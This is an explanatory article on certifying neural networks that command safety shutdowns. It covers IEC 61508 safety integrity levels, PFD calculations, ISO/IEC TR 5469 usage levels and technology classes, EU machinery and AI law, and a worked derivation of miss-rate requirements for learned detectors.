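# Certifying learned models to command safety shutdowns

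## What a shutdown loop is and what certification asks of it

A safety shutdown loop is a chain of devices that senses a dangerous condition in a plant or machine and forces the equipment into a safe state. For example, a gauge detects too much pressure in a tank, and a controller closes a valve in response. Such systems belong to the engineering discipline of functional safety, whose central standard is the seven-part IEC 61508, first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1998. Process plants, railways, carmakers and machine builders have their own variants. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

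In certification, an independent body examines a product and how its maker developed it, then attests that both meet the standard. This process is well established for valves and hand-written programs. It suits neural networks badly because their behaviour is learned from data, not written down by an engineer. But networks can recognise things in a camera picture that are very hard to describe in written rules, such as a drifting plume of gas, so a plant owner may well want one to control a valve. How hard it is to certify such a network depends on what the standards require of an ordinary loop.

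### Sensor, logic and final element

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides a loop into sensors, a logic solver (usually a programmable controller) and final elements, which are the valves, relays or circuit breakers that act on the equipment. In one of the text's examples, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank. The logic solver compares the reading with a "high high" setpoint, which is above the "high" setpoint that only sounds an alarm. When the pressure passes "high high", the solver switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve, which lets the large shutdown valve close. This whole sequence is one safety function, defined as a specified action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. Requirements apply to the function from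 end to end, so a very good sensor can't make up for a poor valve.

A plant also has an ordinary control system, which keeps pressures, flows and temperatures within their normal range. Process plants give the shutdown system its own sensors, logic and final elements, because a fault in the control system may itself create the hazard. Norway's offshore regulations also require this independence. In practice, the independence is not always complete. Lundteigen notes that two shutdown systems on one platform sometimes share a large valve, provided that each has its own solenoid to operate it. Railway signalling and much machinery do not separate control from safety, because any failure of normal operation can be dangerous at once, so engineers build the control system to safety standards.

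Gas leaks have their own arrangement, in which detectors report to a fire-and-gas system that passes confirmed leaks to the emergency shutdown system. The response can include closing valves, stopping fans, starting fire pumps and cutting the main power to keep electrical equipment from igniting the gas. Because one detection sets off so many actions, the Norwegian offshore industry's guideline treats "detect gas" and each response as separate functions.

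### Demands, safe states and spurious trips

A demand is an occasion when the hazard arises and the safety function has to act. IEC 61508 classifies safety functions by how often demands occur. A function with at most one demand a year operates in low-demand mode, one with more than that operates in high-demand mode, and one that keeps the equipment safe as part of normal running operates in continuous mode. The limit of one demand a year is somewhat arbitrary, and most shutdown functions fall far below it. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) gives the usual range as one demand every 10 years to one every 10,000 years. A shutdown valve may therefore stay open for a decade without the plant's daily operation showing whether it would still close.

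The safe state is the condition of the equipment in which the hazard cannot cause harm. For oil and gas facilities, it is nearly always "stopped" or "closed". Elsewhere, the safe state may require equipment to keep running. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water flowing, an aircraft has to fly on to an airport, and some chemical processes are safer if a reaction runs to its end. Where stopping is safe, designers can make devices fail-safe, so that a foreseeable fault automatically puts them in the safe state. For example, a spring closes a valve if it loses power. A transmitter that detects an internal fault sends a reading outside its valid range, which the logic can respond to.

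This protection does little when a network fails to detect a leak. The network outputs the same "no gas" as on a quiet day, and no loss of power or signal triggers the spring. A demand that the learned model fails to detect is a miss, while a protective action taken without a demand is a spurious trip. Functional safety standards class a failure that causes a trip as a safe failure, and its consequence is mainly lost production. Spurious trips can still be dangerous, because stopping and restarting a large facility unexpectedly carries its own risks, and an airbag that fires on an open road can make the driver lose control. In a detector with an adjustable threshold, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases spurious trips.

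### The four safety integrity levels

A risk analysis of the plant determines how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and engineers convert that reduction into a safety integrity level (SIL). For low-demand functions, the measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not act when a demand occurs. For high-demand and continuous functions, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

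| Level | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL 2 shutdown function may fail at most about once in a hundred demands. The committee that set the bands never published its reasons, but Lundteigen plausibly suggests in *Reliability Analysis* that a function that fails more than one time in ten hardly counts as a safety function, and that a claim of better than one in 100,000 is not generally credible, partly because a function that acts so rarely can never accumulate enough data to support it. The lack of data becomes a much more pressing problem when the failures to be counted are a network's misses.

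Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2, and more rarely SIL 3, because they have several independent layers of protection. Railway signalling has to meet SIL 4 because nothing else prevents a wrong green light from causing harm. But a function at a higher level tends to cost more, to be harder to maintain and to stop production more often.

### Where the hardware figure comes from

The standards divide failures by cause. A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown that happens at an unpredictable time because of corrosion, fatigue or wear. A systematic failure comes from an error in the specification, design, installation or use, and it happens again whenever the same conditions recur. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector installed on the wrong part of the ceiling, which may never detect smoke even though all its components work.

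The usual PFD calculation deals with the random kind, and in particular with dangerous failures that no automatic diagnostic picks up. These stay hidden until somebody carries out a proof test, a periodic check that exercises the device to see whether it still works. Call the rate of such failures λ and the time between proof tests T. Assume that the device works at the start of each interval and that its failure rate is constant. The probability that it has failed by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is almost exactly λt. A demand may come at any moment between tests, so the figure that matters is the average over the interval:

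PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The formula is easy to remember because a failure during the test interval occurs, on average, halfway through, and so stays hidden for T/2. With λ at one failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the formula gives 0.00438. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that this number is also the fraction of time the function is down. Here that is about 38 hours a year, during which the failure goes undetected.

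The approximation introduces negligible error. Keeping the exponential gives 0.00437. Lundteigen also uses the fuller IEC formula, which adds the hours lost to repairs and to failures that diagnostics catch, and gets 0.00441.

The assumption that a proof test finds every failure is weaker. A plant can test its shutdown valves one by one and never test all of them closing together on the same hydraulic supply. Lundteigen cites coverage of 85% to 95% as an example, and Brissaud and Oliveira treat dangerous failures that only a real demand can reveal as a separate class. If the yearly test finds 90% of the same valve's hidden failures and the other 10% accumulate over eight years until an overhaul, the average PFD rises from 0.0044 to about 0.0074 (the 90% and the eight years come from one of Brissaud and Oliveira's cases).

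### Why software gets rules instead of a rate

Until the 1980s, shutdown logic consisted of electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers doubted that they belonged in a shutdown system. Lundteigen lists four objections: program logic was harder to follow and check than a relay circuit; a software fault could stay hidden for years until an unusual operating condition triggered it; programs were easy to change, and each change might introduce a new fault; and there was no agreed method for developing shutdown software. Most of these objections could also be raised against neural networks today.

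The standard calls for a numerical demonstration only for random hardware failures. Assessors judge software qualitatively, by how its makers specified, designed, built and checked it. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* reprints a 2005 IEC text that explains why. Hardware degrades physically, and statistics describe the results well. Software does not wear out, and all its failures are systematic. Engineers did not widely accept that conventional reliability analysis applies to systematic failures. Strictly speaking, a program has no SIL of its own. "SIL 2 software" is shorthand for software whose developers used techniques suitable for a particular SIL 2 function.

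IEC 61508 lists those techniques in long tables and grades them by level. A strongly typed programming language, whose compiler catches many misuses of data, is "highly recommended" at all four levels. Systematic analysis of the language's error-prone parts is highly recommended from SIL 3 upwards. The tables discourage pointers, recursion and other constructs that are hard to verify. Manufacturers translate these recommendations into rules for their customers. For example, the safety manual for one ABB controller forbids loops in safety programs written in the controller's text-based language.

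The work follows a V shape. Engineers start on the left side, refining a written requirement step by step into an architecture, a system design, modules and code. On the right side, they test modules, then combinations of modules, then the whole system, each against the description at the same level on the left. A requirement such as "trip the reactor on high pressure" becomes a particular input channel on a particular card, and a reviewer can trace the connection in either direction. Independent assessors then examine the project through spot checks and interviews. In the process industry, at least one such assessment must take place before start-up. Certification bodies such as TÜV and exida issue the certificates.

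For software, the evidence is mostly about the people and the process, and it depends on having a written requirement to trace from. This is reasonable for a few pages of trip logic, which a competent reviewer can read in full, but it is little help in estimating how often the program will be wrong.

Random and systematic failures are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Lundteigen observes that maintenance crews find many failures with systematic causes and often repair them without removing the cause, so analysts include these failures in the failure rates. Manufacturers leave them out, so their rates tend to look very good.

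### Learned models and their place in the loop

A learned model is a function, here usually a neural network, that is fitted to data rather than written as rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the examples in a training set. Developers use a second set, the validation data, to choose between versions of the model. They hold back a third set, the test data, to estimate how the finished model will perform on new inputs. For a leak detector, the examples would be infrared clips, each labelled "leak" or "no leak".

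Any such estimate depends on the system's operating domain and its operational profile. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, including the gases, distances and weather. The operational profile is how often each kind of input or demand occurs in real use. Two sites can share an operating domain but have very different profiles if one gets mostly violent ruptures and the other mostly slow seepage from old flanges.

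The obvious place for a model is directly behind the sensor, where it turns pictures into a "gas" signal for conventional logic to act on. It could also sit in the logic solver and weigh readings from several sensors against one another. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) draws it there, surrounded by voting and limiting logic and by a supervisory component that can switch control to a simple backup. Models that monitor a valve for early signs of wear or help engineers sort failure reports play no part in commanding a shutdown. The presentation treats these supporting roles as the natural ones and expects AI inside a safety function only "in rare cases". If a wear monitor is wrong, the valve still gets its regular proof test, but if the only leak detector misses a leak, the valve stays open.

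### A gas leak, a camera and a budget

In a hypothetical version of that last case, an infrared camera monitors a compressor at a gas plant, and a neural network examines the images. When the network reports a leak, the logic solver cuts power to a solenoid, a spring closes the shutdown valve and the gas supply stops. For simplicity, detection and closure form a single loop here. Leaks large enough to matter occur less than once a year, so the low-demand column applies. The risk analysis calls for SIL 2, so the loop's PFD must stay below 0.01. All figures are illustrative.

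The loop fails if any one of its parts fails, and for small probabilities one can simply add them up.

| Part of the loop | Share of the PFD |
|---|---|
| Shutdown valve (λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly proof test) | 0.0044 |
| Logic solver | 0.0001 |
| Camera hardware | 0.0005 |
| Left for the model's misses | about 0.005 |
| Limit for the whole loop | 0.01 |

The model may miss roughly one leak in 200.

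The model's entry is different in kind from the ones above it. The valve's share follows from λT/2, and testing every six months would halve it. More frequent testing would not reduce the model's share, because a network that cannot detect a certain sort of plume before a proof test still cannot detect it afterward. Its miss probability therefore stays constant instead of rising between tests and falling after them. IEC 61508 also does not require anyone to quantify a systematic shortcoming and add it to the hardware figure.

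There is still a precedent for doing so. The PDS method, which the Norwegian offshore industry uses to calculate reliability, includes a term for the probability that a component fails because of a hidden fault no functional test can reveal. Lundteigen (2007) describes such failures as often systematic. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the formula, which adds this term to the PFD and the downtime for testing and repair. A model's misses fit this term well, as long as someone can determine its size.

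The allowance of 0.005 also depends on the valve. With 90% test coverage and an eight-year overhaul, as in the calculation above, the valve contributes 0.0074 and leaves the model about 0.002, or one miss in 500 leaks. In a worked example, Lundteigen uses a valve failure rate of three per million hours. A single valve of that quality, tested once a year, has a PFD of 0.013, which exceeds the SIL 2 limit on its own. Testing the original valve twice a year raises the model's allowance to about 0.007.

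The operational profile can change the other side of the comparison, the network's miss rate, by just as much. Suppose the network misses 0.1% of large plumes and 4% of faint ones. On test data with nine large plumes for every faint one, it misses 0.49% overall, just within the allowance of 0.005 (0.5%). At a plant where half the real leaks are faint, the same network misses about 2%, four times the allowance.

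## What the functional safety standards allow

The current edition of IEC 61508 does not ban neural networks from safety functions. Its software part, IEC 61508-3:2010, advises against one use of artificial intelligence, and a leak detector arguably falls outside that use. But the standard offers no method for showing that a network is dependable enough, and the committees are still drafting the documents that should provide one.

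### The 2010 restriction

The tables of graded techniques in IEC 61508-3 include "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an Analog Devices engineer, reports that the technique is "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and that developers who use it anyway should justify their choice. A developer may therefore still use the technique in a SIL 2 function, but has to persuade the assessor.

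The entry is narrow if read literally. The standard's description of the technique, part of which the blog post quotes, is about AI that supports "supervisory actions" in "diverse channels of a system". A network that recognises gas in a picture doesn't correct faults or supervise anything, so its developer could argue that the entry does not apply. This would not help much, because all the other tables would still apply, and they are written for software that has a written specification and code a person can read.

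In practice, engineers read the entry as a rule about AI in general. The blog post does so, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) goes further and says IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. That overstates the text of the standard, though many plant owners may well have drawn the same conclusion from it.

A gas plant would normally apply IEC 61511, the process industry's variant. Myklebust and colleagues adapted its lifecycle, the sequence of steps from risk analysis to decommissioning, for safety functions that contain a model. They had to add steps for analysing the hazards the AI introduces, preparing data, training and testing the model, watching for changes in its inputs, and deciding when to retrain it. Existing functional safety standards cover none of these steps, although some IEC 61508 methods may be relevant. Myklebust and colleagues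 also leave open how to divide the subject between IEC 61508, which product makers use, and IEC 61511, which plant designers and operators use.

### Six usage levels

ISO and IEC addressed the gap in 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies an AI application by how directly it affects a safety function (the usage level) and by how far developers can show that the technology meets functional safety requirements (the technology class).

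The usage levels run from A1, the most direct, to D. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at a gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make the function's decisions automatically | A network detects a leak and the valve closes |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make those decisions | A model warns maintenance staff about a dirty camera lens |
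| B1 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool writes trip logic for the controller |
| B2 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A tool helps write the software for a diagnostic display |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A control model runs the compressor closer to its pressure limit, so demands become more frequent |
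| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A model on an isolated computer predicts the plant's electricity use |

A model's level does not determine how much its failure matters. According to the report, a diagnostic model at level A2 may be a minor aid or critical to safety. If the dirty-lens warning is the only sign that the camera can no longer see, the plant is unprotected when that warning fails.

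The border between levels C and D is also less clear than it looks. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. One set of models estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings, and another model predicts how the gas will spread. Operators see a map of expected concentrations with confidence bounds. A separate shutdown system on a conventional controller closes the valves when the hydrogen reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4% in air, whatever the AI predicts. Because the shutdown system doesn't depend on the AI, the designers put the AI at level D.

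Level C seems a better fit. The forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid an emergency shutdown. If it works, the shutdown system will face fewer demands, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as its example of level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could also lead operators to wait. The choice matters in practice because TR 5469 accepts a model that keeps learning in operation only at level D. Flehmig and colleagues mention such learning as useful in complex environments.

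### Three technology classes

Technology class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are only partly sufficient, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which neither existing standards nor any known additional methods are adequate.

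The classes apply to individual parts of a product. A network runs on software libraries that do ordinary arithmetic, and engineers can review those as class I. The network itself is more likely to be class II or III. The class depends on whether people can understand and check the result, so even a model fitted to data can be class I. An engineer can compare the two coefficients of a fitted straight line with known physics, but not the millions of parameters in a network.

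An annex to TR 5469 reviews the software tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row for which entries apply to AI. Error-detecting codes, fixed memory allocation and version control apply much as they do to other software. Rules about programming languages work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model.

The written requirement causes problems much earlier. The annex gives the example of a car that must detect all pedestrians, which is hard to specify because the definition must cover every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. A requirement to detect every gas leak has the same weakness. But the annex also cites existing standards for person-detecting equipment, which break the task into measurable conditions, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace and test such a requirement whether or not the detector uses AI.

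For class II, the report divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that address them and derive acceptance criteria. For the leak detector's data stage, a desirable property might be that the training clips include faint leaks in rain. The method could be to compare the clips with the plant's leak records, and the criterion could be a minimum number of clips for each combination of gas, distance and weather. Developers then use the criteria from all three stages to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable under the usual principles, such as "as low as reasonably practicable". Because developers choose the properties case by case, two competent teams could set quite different criteria for the same camera.

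### Combining the two scales

TR 5469 combines levels and classes in a table, which it offers as an example of a classification. Levels A1 to C all have the same entries, so a shorter version is possible:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards can be applied | An appropriate set of requirements, drawn from existing standards and additional considerations | No adequate methods known in 2024 | Not accepted |
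| D | Existing standards can be applied | Existing standards can be applied | Existing standards can be applied | Possible |

Whether a network may close a valve depends almost entirely on the meaning of "appropriate". The Bureau of Indian Standards text reviews possible methods at length and includes some worked examples, but it doesn't give developers a checklist that would be sufficient. The table also omits SILs, so a class II model has the same entry in a SIL 1 function as in a SIL 3 function, which may fail only a hundredth as often. The report does make clear that using AI doesn't change the level of safety a system needs.

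The report's table requires learning to end before the model goes into service at levels A1 to C. If a model keeps adapting, its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested, and the test results gradually lose their value as evidence. Another clause advises only that developers consider adaptive systems "very carefully" at levels A to C, but developers would be unwise to rely on it when the table is explicit. Neither rule prevents them from retraining the network offline and installing a new version, which then needs its own evidence.

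### Where the gas-leak network falls

The network in the running example is at usage level A1, because its output closes the valve without anyone's approval. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it satisfies the restriction on learning.

The network's technology class is harder to determine. Whether it belongs in class II or class III depends on whether suitable methods exist for showing the properties that the loop needs, not on the network's architecture. Here, those properties include missing fewer than about one leak in 200. A developer with thousands of well-documented leak recordings from similar plants might be able to show this, but a developer with the same network and only 60 recordings could not. The developer therefore has to establish class II in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and can't simply declare it at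 the start of the project.

The owner could also change the usage level. Suppose the plant already has conventional gas detectors that reduce the risk to a tolerable level on their own, and the network adds another way to trip the valve. Under TR 5469, level C includes AI that clearly lowers the risk further, as long as the risk would still be acceptable if the AI failed. The network would then arguably belong in level C, even though it still commands the valve. The engineers would have to make sure it could not interfere with the conventional detectors, and the risk analysis could not depend on the network detecting anything.

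### From guidance to requirements

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it is informative: it describes and suggests but contains no requirements that a product could comply with. Developers can cite it in a safety case to show that their approach follows recognised thinking, but the assessor can still disagree. No one can truthfully certify that a network "complies with TR 5469" in the way that a controller complies with IEC 61508.

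Myklebust and colleagues, two of whom work on functional safety standards, nevertheless expected certification bodies to start requiring such documents in practice. TR 5469 is at the first stage of the formal route to greater authority shown in their presentation. A technical report leads to a technical specification, which does contain requirements, and then to a European standard. If the EU publishes a reference to that standard in its Official Journal, the standard becomes harmonised, and manufacturers can use it to show that they comply with EU law.

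The third edition of IEC 61508 should give the classes more weight. IEC (2026) still lists Part 1 as in development after the November vote. The draft sent to national committees in early 2025, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), brings AI into the scope of Part 1. It covers class I software, and class II software "in combination with the additional requirements" of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope sentence does not mention class III, which therefore appears to be excluded.

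A note in the same draft allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs, including class III. A manufacturer could therefore sell a computer with a SIL 3 certificate to run a network that nobody knows how to assess. The certificate would cover only the hardware, so it would not show how often the network misses leaks.

The 2025 draft of Part 3, which covers software, is worded differently. In the scope that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment under the same title, the relevant item says that the standard applies to class I, followed by a semicolon and the words "software technology class II and III" with no verb. If the drafters left out "does not apply to", Part 3 would exclude class II and contradict Part 1. If they meant to continue the list, Part 3 would cover class III, for which TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods. The wording in Part 1 makes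 more sense, but a developer would look first at Part 3.

IEC's summaries of the final drafts do not resolve this. The Part 1 summary mentions a clarification about AI in the scope, but the Part 3 (2026) summary does not list AI among the significant changes. The Part 3 summary does mention guidance on "data driven systems", but the corresponding annex in IEC's 2025 draft covers systems that users configure with application data, an older and much simpler subject than machine learning. TR 5469 noted that the old "fault correction" entry was under review, but IEC's summary of Part 7 (2026), which describes the techniques, does not mention the entry.

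The 2025 wording makes class II depend on TS 22440, a series that AI and functional safety specialists are writing in a joint group, according to BSI. The original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, said that existing standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes adoption difficult for industry. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes it as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain worked examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

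If the third edition appears in early 2027 with the 2025 wording, its scope could include class II software before the additional requirements exist. An assessor given the leak network then would have to work from TR 5469, any available drafts, and the developer's own argument.

The railway industry seems to be moving more cautiously. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a summary of a draft amendment on railway software, emphasises non-safety-critical software and help with development, such as choosing which tests to run first or drafting documentation. These uses are much closer to level B2 than to a network that commands a brake.

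### European machinery and AI law

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is one of two EU laws that will matter to someone selling such a detector in Europe. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to involve an independent conformity assessment body for certain products, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. For many other machines, the manufacturer can carry out the assessment alone.

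"Self-evolving" could mean any network whose behaviour came from training, or only components that continue to change in use, which would exclude the fixed leak network. The narrower reading would be odd, because the special procedure would then apply mainly to components that TR 5469 already rules out at level A1. Planning for the independent assessment is the safer choice for a manufacturer.

The AI Act, (EU) 2024/1689, classifies some AI systems as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply, according to an extract in Myklebust and colleagues. A leak detector at a compressor station on a public gas network would probably count as high-risk. A detector inside a chemical factory is a less clear case, because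 the factory uses gas but does not supply it.

In 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, including gas supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU's product safety laws.

The two laws determine who must assess a gas detector and what its maker must document, but neither sets a maximum miss rate. That leaves the functional safety standards to address whether one miss in 200 is achievable.

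### What a certificate covers

A sales brochure for the leak detector could list several kinds of certificate, only some of which are relevant to the valve. A functional safety certificate covers a particular device and the SIL of the functions it is suitable for, but the device doesn't have a SIL by itself. The IEC draft of Part 1 allows developers to apply the standard to one part of a safety function but provides no final SIL for that part. A component can instead have a systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4, which expresses confidence that its makers have avoided and controlled systematic failures well enough for the corresponding SIL. The third edition is supposed to make this distinction clearer.

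Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is very different because it covers how an organisation manages its AI work. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the standard is not a technical specification for individual systems and that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. A company could have excellent procedures for approving and reviewing its models and still sell a camera that misses one leak in ten.

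Some schemes do examine the individual application. The same paper describes a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer for assessing fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Such an assessment could provide useful evidence about a leak detector's data and robustness. But to support a SIL 2 claim, an assessor would need to connect that evidence to a particular safety function, its operating domain and its PFD budget. The same is true of a general AI quality certificate from a TÜV company, even though TÜV companies also issue SIL certificates.

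### Reasons for caution and the case for admission

The oldest objection to AI in safety functions is complexity. The Analog Devices post cites a remark by the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. Conventional trip logic is usually of the first kind. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, states that the complexity of deep learning prevents a full description of the system, which makes a full evaluation difficult. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications.

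TR 5469 adds a reason that is particularly serious for shutdown loops, which exist for rare events. A learned model tends to follow the common cases in its data, and training it on more observations can steer it away from rare but real behaviour. Years of video from a well-run gas plant may contain no large leak.

One argument for allowing neural networks is that some hazards are hard to detect any other way. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller may be unable to process images reliably. TR 5469 similarly notes that engineers often turn to AI where no scientific model of the phenomenon exists, which is also where compliance is hardest to demonstrate. If gas is seeping from old flanges at an outdoor plant, for example, there may be no established detector that reliably responds to it. Excluding the network would then leave the leak undetected, whereas a network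 that missed one leak in 20 would still prevent a lot of harm.

Some arguments for admission are weaker. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* argues that IEC 61508 has held back AI in sustainable energy, citing the reduction of carbon emissions from coal-fired power stations as an example. This is a reason to use AI in ordinary plant control, with a conventional safety system as protection, but it gives little reason to let AI command the shutdown.

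In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and there is uncertainty. It also explains that where no established standard exists, a developer can argue for a system's safety from first principles. According to the guidance, AI can't satisfy conventional good practice in the usual way, so alternative safety arguments should close the gap. This seems reasonable, provided those arguments use different kinds of evidence and don't lower the safety target.

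According to Myklebust and colleagues, representatives of Siemens and Nvidia led the work on IEC 61508 in 2024, and Nvidia led the work on TR 5469. Nvidia sells processors for neural networks, so it has a commercial interest in rules that allow such networks. TR 5469 nevertheless restricts their use. At levels A1 to C, it offers no route for class III and rules out learning in operation.

For the leaking flanges, the owner can install the network at level C if the plant is acceptably safe without it. The network may then add some protection, but the owner claims nothing for it in the risk analysis. The main drawback would be spurious trips. If the plant is not acceptably safe without the network, the owner has to claim a definite amount of risk reduction, not just an improvement over having no detector. That claim puts the network at level A1 and requires evidence of how often it misses leaks.

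## Turning a hazard target into a requirement on the model

A network's probability of failure comes from randomness in the plant, which determines the pictures the network receives. Unlike a valve that might stick, a network with fixed parameters gives the same output every time it receives the same picture.

### The failure probability of a fixed network

Suppose a leak detector recognises every kind of leak except a faint plume in front of wet concrete, which it always misses. If 0.5% of the plant's leaks look like that, the probability that the detector misses the next leak is 0.005.

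The general calculation takes every input that the network gets wrong and adds up how often those inputs occur in the operational profile:

P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of input x, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates this sum with the PFD of IEC 61508. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows that, for a yes-or-no classifier, the sum also equals the generalisation error (the average error on new inputs), as long as every wrong answer counts the same.

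For a shutdown function, the sum should cover only demands, the inputs that require a shutdown. If it covered every picture from a camera that records one leak in ten years, a network that always output "no gas" would have a failure probability close to zero. Nobody can list all possible pictures, so the failure probability can't be calculated from the formula and has to be estimated by testing.

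### From flight hours to signs

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, uses this definition to derive a limit for a neural network from a hazard target. The network is part of a system that helps pilots taxi at an airport. It checks camera images of the view ahead for "No Entry" signs, and a simple rule determines whether enough images contain one. If so, a controller warns the crew. The system can also brake the aircraft by itself, but Pai leaves that function out of the derivation. The derivation therefore covers only a warning to a person, which is a less demanding role than commanding the protective action.

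The severity of a failure determines the target. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a faulty alert reduces safety margins only slightly. Aviation guidance classes this as "minor" and allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over an average flight of four hours. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, allocates a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to the learned component's failure to confirm a sign. Because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The paper states this per flight, but it works as a limit for each sign, so the component may miss one sign in 5,000.

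Including a network's misses in a fault tree departs from aviation practice, which uses fault trees only for hardware failures and controls software through development rules, much as IEC 61508 does. Pai replies that the arithmetic works with any probability, and that the tree is only used to set the requirement, not to show that the network meets it.

Aviation has an official table that links severity to probability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also uses hazard analysis and fault trees to set a target for a learned component, but finds no existing standard it could apply to the whole system. It relies instead on general principles such as "as low as reasonably practicable", which leave much more to judgement than aviation's table does.

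### From signs to images

The time available for detection depends on how fast the aircraft is moving and how quickly it can stop. It taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow it by at most 6 m/s². At top taxi speed, it travels about 66 metres before it stops. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design uses a window of 12 images.

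The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the binomial formula gives:

P(sign missed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a network that misses one image in ten would miss about one sign in 20,000.

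| Requirement | Final figure |
|---|---|
| Probability of missing a sign | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Detections needed to confirm a sign | At least 6 of 12 |
| Probability of missing the sign in one image | At most 0.1 |
| Recall, the share of images with a sign in which the network detects it | At least 0.9 |
| Generalisation error | At most 0.124 |
| Share of misses in a window | At most 0.187 |
| Independent samples | At least 26,393 |

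The figure of 0.187 is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. It makes little sense as a limit for every window, because a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and independent errors would exceed it in about one window in nine, even though the rule can still confirm a sign after six misses. The sample size comes from a general statistical bound, with a tolerance of half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124.

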